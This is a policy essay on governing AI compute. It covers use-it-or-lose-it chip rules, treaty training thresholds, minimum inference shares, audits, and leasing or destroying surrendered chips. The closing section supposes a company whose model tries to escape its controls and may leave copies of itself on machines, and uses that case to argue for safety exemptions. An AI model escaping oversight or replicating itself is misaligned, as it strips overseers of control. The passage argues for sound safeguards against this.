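The hardest setting for a use-it-or-lose-it rule would be the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run of more than 10²².

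By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 H100s would reach the upper threshold in about 12 days. A lease large enough to create a serious frontier challenger would therefore be mostly useless for training unless the coalition granted an exception.

The agreement would also control where chips are kept. Countries would have to put every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents in a declared facility within 120 days and update their registers at least every 90 days. Anyone planning to move chips would normally need to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Chips would have to stay off if inspectors could not verify their work.

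A government could hardly take those chips away for being idle. Even where inspectors allowed some use, an owner might leave chips off because monitoring was expensive or permission was slow. A use-it-or-lose-it rule would need so many exceptions that it might cover very little.

Some sharing would still be possible. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay in place. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into larger facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A startup could rent idle chips in the same building to run an existing model, without moving anything or training above the limits. The draft also lets the coalition make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including some larger training runs.

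That would give newcomers a chance to sell services, but not to catch up by training better models. The ban would entrench the leading models much more than any distribution of chips could. But the leaders could not use their extra chips to get further ahead, so the case for forcing them to share would be weaker.

The draft also allows for a production cap. The coalition could limit yearly output so that countries could replace old chips and expand modestly, but not stockpile enough chips to create superintelligence quickly after withdrawing. Leasing existing chips in place would not add to the stock, so it would be compatible with the production cap as long as inspectors could control what the tenants did.

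### Making outside use a brake on AI research

Some proposals aim to slow AI development by making AI companies serve outsiders. They rely on the fact that a chip used for inference, such as answering a customer's questions, can't train a new model at the same time.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that frontier companies might have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on inference for external customers and at least 25 percent on published safety research. That would leave up to 5 percent for making their models more capable, or 50,000 chips for a company with a million. If the minimum for external inference were 100 percent, the company would have to leave idle any chips those customers didn't need, so the rule would amount to a pause.

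Companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, except for some secrets such as a model's design. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and much research is both. Publication reduces the need to distinguish them, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would have to share the benefits with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the arrangements worked. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

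The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, takes a more cautious approach in an August 2026 report. It proposes first setting thresholds for severe risks from AI that automates AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences against misuse. The institute doesn't propose fixed percentages and says conditions do not yet justify this shift. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, to prepare guidelines in advance, including ways to keep the companies commercially viable.

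Either approach suits a cap better than a simple use-it-or-lose-it rule because it distinguishes between kinds of computing. A company can satisfy the simple rule by training a more powerful model, which is what the cap is supposed to delay. That training would not count toward a 70 percent minimum for outside inference.

The two kinds of rule could still conflict. Suppose a company has a million chips, but its customers need only 350,000 for inference. If outside inference must be at least 70 percent of the compute the company uses, it can run no more than 500,000 chips. A use-it-or-lose-it rule would penalise it for leaving the other 500,000 idle, even though the 70 percent rule barred it from using them. The government could lease those chips to smaller companies, but if they used them for AI research, total research might still go up.

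### Auditors and loopholes

The AI Futures Project would enforce the minimums with independent auditors who have much the same access as employees. They would check that outside inference really was for outside customers. The project thinks harsh penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough for a purely domestic rule, though auditors would be better. An international agreement would probably need monitoring hardware as well, since governments can tamper with equipment in ways that companies rarely could.

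Besides counting chips, auditors would also have to check what happened to the output. A company could ask a friendly customer to generate training data with its model and then buy the data back, or it could train on its ordinary customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* similarly distinguishes inference that serves outside users from inference that forms part of a training programme inside the company.

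Customers might do AI research for themselves. A rival developer could pay for millions of answers about how to build a better model, and every one would count as outside inference. Banning the purchase of AI-generated data doesn't solve this, because the rival keeps the results. A separate proposal from the AI Futures Project would help. It would let companies use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. To enforce this, auditors would have to recognise AI research in a customer's work, which would be much harder than recognising it inside a few large companies.

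More outside use also makes distillation easier. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, gaining some of the benefit without paying for the original training. This matters most to companies with little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing the American companies would also slow their Chinese competitors, who would have weaker models to copy. That is plausible for future models, but requiring a minimum amount of outside inference could still help competitors catch up with current models.

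Revenue from customers could weaken the limit on research over time. If a company with a million chips earned enough to buy another million, its 5 percent share for improving models would grow from 50,000 chips to 100,000. A cap on chip production makes this less likely, because companies cannot all double their chips at once. But the richest companies could still outbid the others for new chips, so the percentage allowed for research might have to fall as a company grew. The AI Futures Project would let regulators adjust the percentages as they measured how quickly models were improving.

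It also acknowledges that fixed percentages would slow progress most at relatively low capability levels, while the dangerous period would come later, when AI systems were doing most of the research. Companies could also generate useful data before the rule began, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models with less compute.

Audits could also intrude on customers' privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would give governments physical access to nearly all AI inference, at a time when people would use AI for business, politics and much else. A domestic audit need not go so far. Inspectors could start with billing records and samples, and look at a conversation only when they had reason to suspect that a customer was fake. But the less inspectors saw, the more easily a compute holder could disguise internal research as outside use.

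### Destroying or replacing surrendered chips

A government could prevent any increase in computing by destroying the chips that owners forfeit for not using them, which would also leave fewer chips available for a sudden violation. The MIRI draft discusses a more extreme version, in which governments would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough to develop superintelligence. The draft does not recommend this, because it would also stop people from using safe AI. But it requires inspectors to treat surplus or broken chips as working until somebody certifies their destruction, which would be a sensible precaution under any retirement scheme.

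Destroying spare chips, however, would not help newcomers. It would make the remaining chips scarcer, which would suit an incumbent that wanted to keep its spare chips from a rival. If the government paid market value for them, it would be paying the incumbent for an outcome the incumbent wanted.

A better version would destroy some of the surrendered chips and lease out the rest. To keep total computing constant, the number leased should be:

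chips leased = chips surrendered × old utilisation ÷ new utilisation

Suppose an owner surrenders 20,000 chips that it used 30 percent of the time. Those chips did as much computing as 6,000 chips in constant use. If the new users keep their chips busy 80 percent of the time, the government can keep total computing the same by leasing out 7,500 chips and destroying the other 12,500.

Destroying 12,500 working chips seems wasteful when factories are making new ones. The government could instead lease out all 20,000 and reduce the next production quota by 12,500.

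| What happens to the 20,000 chips | Change in computing, as chips in constant use | Change in the world's stock | Chips for lessees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease them all | +10,000 | None | 20,000 |
| Destroy them all | −6,000 | −20,000 | None |
| Lease 7,500 and destroy 12,500 | None | −12,500 | 7,500 |
| Lease them all and cut new output by 12,500 | None | −12,500 compared with the original quota | 20,000 |

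The figures in the last row assume that buyers would also have kept the new chips busy 80 percent of the time. New chips are usually faster, so the government should measure the cut in computing capacity rather than chips, and it might need to remove fewer than 12,500. This is probably the most practical of the four choices because it gives newcomers the most chips without increasing total computing, although companies hoping to buy new hardware would bear part of the burden.

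### Releasing chips only for approved work

A government might allow more computing for clearly useful work, such as medical research or running older models for public services. It could then lease surrendered chips only for those purposes and have inspectors compare the work with the lessee's declaration.

The restriction would have to cover the lessee's other chips too. Suppose a company uses 5,000 of its own chips for medical research and leases another 5,000 under the scheme. It could move the medical work to the leased chips and use its own to train a general model. Every leased chip would be doing approved work, but the scheme would still have made the extra training possible. Leasing only to organisations that don't develop general models would largely prevent this.

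Somebody also has to decide which uses of the compute to approve. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has no real procedure for settling disputes between countries over such decisions. In one of the plan's scenes, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, and their presidents have to negotiate. The Plan A author who replied defended letting countries handle disputes case by case, but was open to better suggestions. Approval would be easier in a domestic leasing scheme, since a statute could list the approved uses and courts could hear appeals. An international scheme should probably begin with a short list of uses that few governments would dispute.

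### Excusing chips that are idle for safety

Suppose a company finds that its new model is trying to escape its controls. It stops running the model, which leaves 100,000 chips idle for 30 days. At $5 per chip-hour, this already costs the company $360 million. If the company might also lose the chips for leaving them idle, it has a strong reason to play down the problem or restart the model too soon.

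The Institute for Progress says policies should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies. A use-it-or-lose-it rule that made no exception for safety would do that. It would also make voluntary pauses harder, since a company that paused would risk losing hardware to others that kept going.

An owner that wanted to withhold chips from a rival could invent a safety problem. To claim a safety exemption, an owner should therefore have to report the problem to an independent auditor and switch off the affected chips. Inspectors should then seal the chips or check their power supply, so that the owner can't secretly use them for its own research. The owner could still choose to leave them idle, so the exemption should expire after perhaps 90 days unless the auditor agrees to extend it.

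The company could often put the chips to other use while it investigated. The danger usually comes from a particular model, so the chips could run an older one for customers, or outside researchers could use them to test the faulty one under strict controls. The auditor could require such uses when they were safe. The chips should stay off if nobody yet knew how the model had got around its controls or whether it had left copies of itself on the machines.
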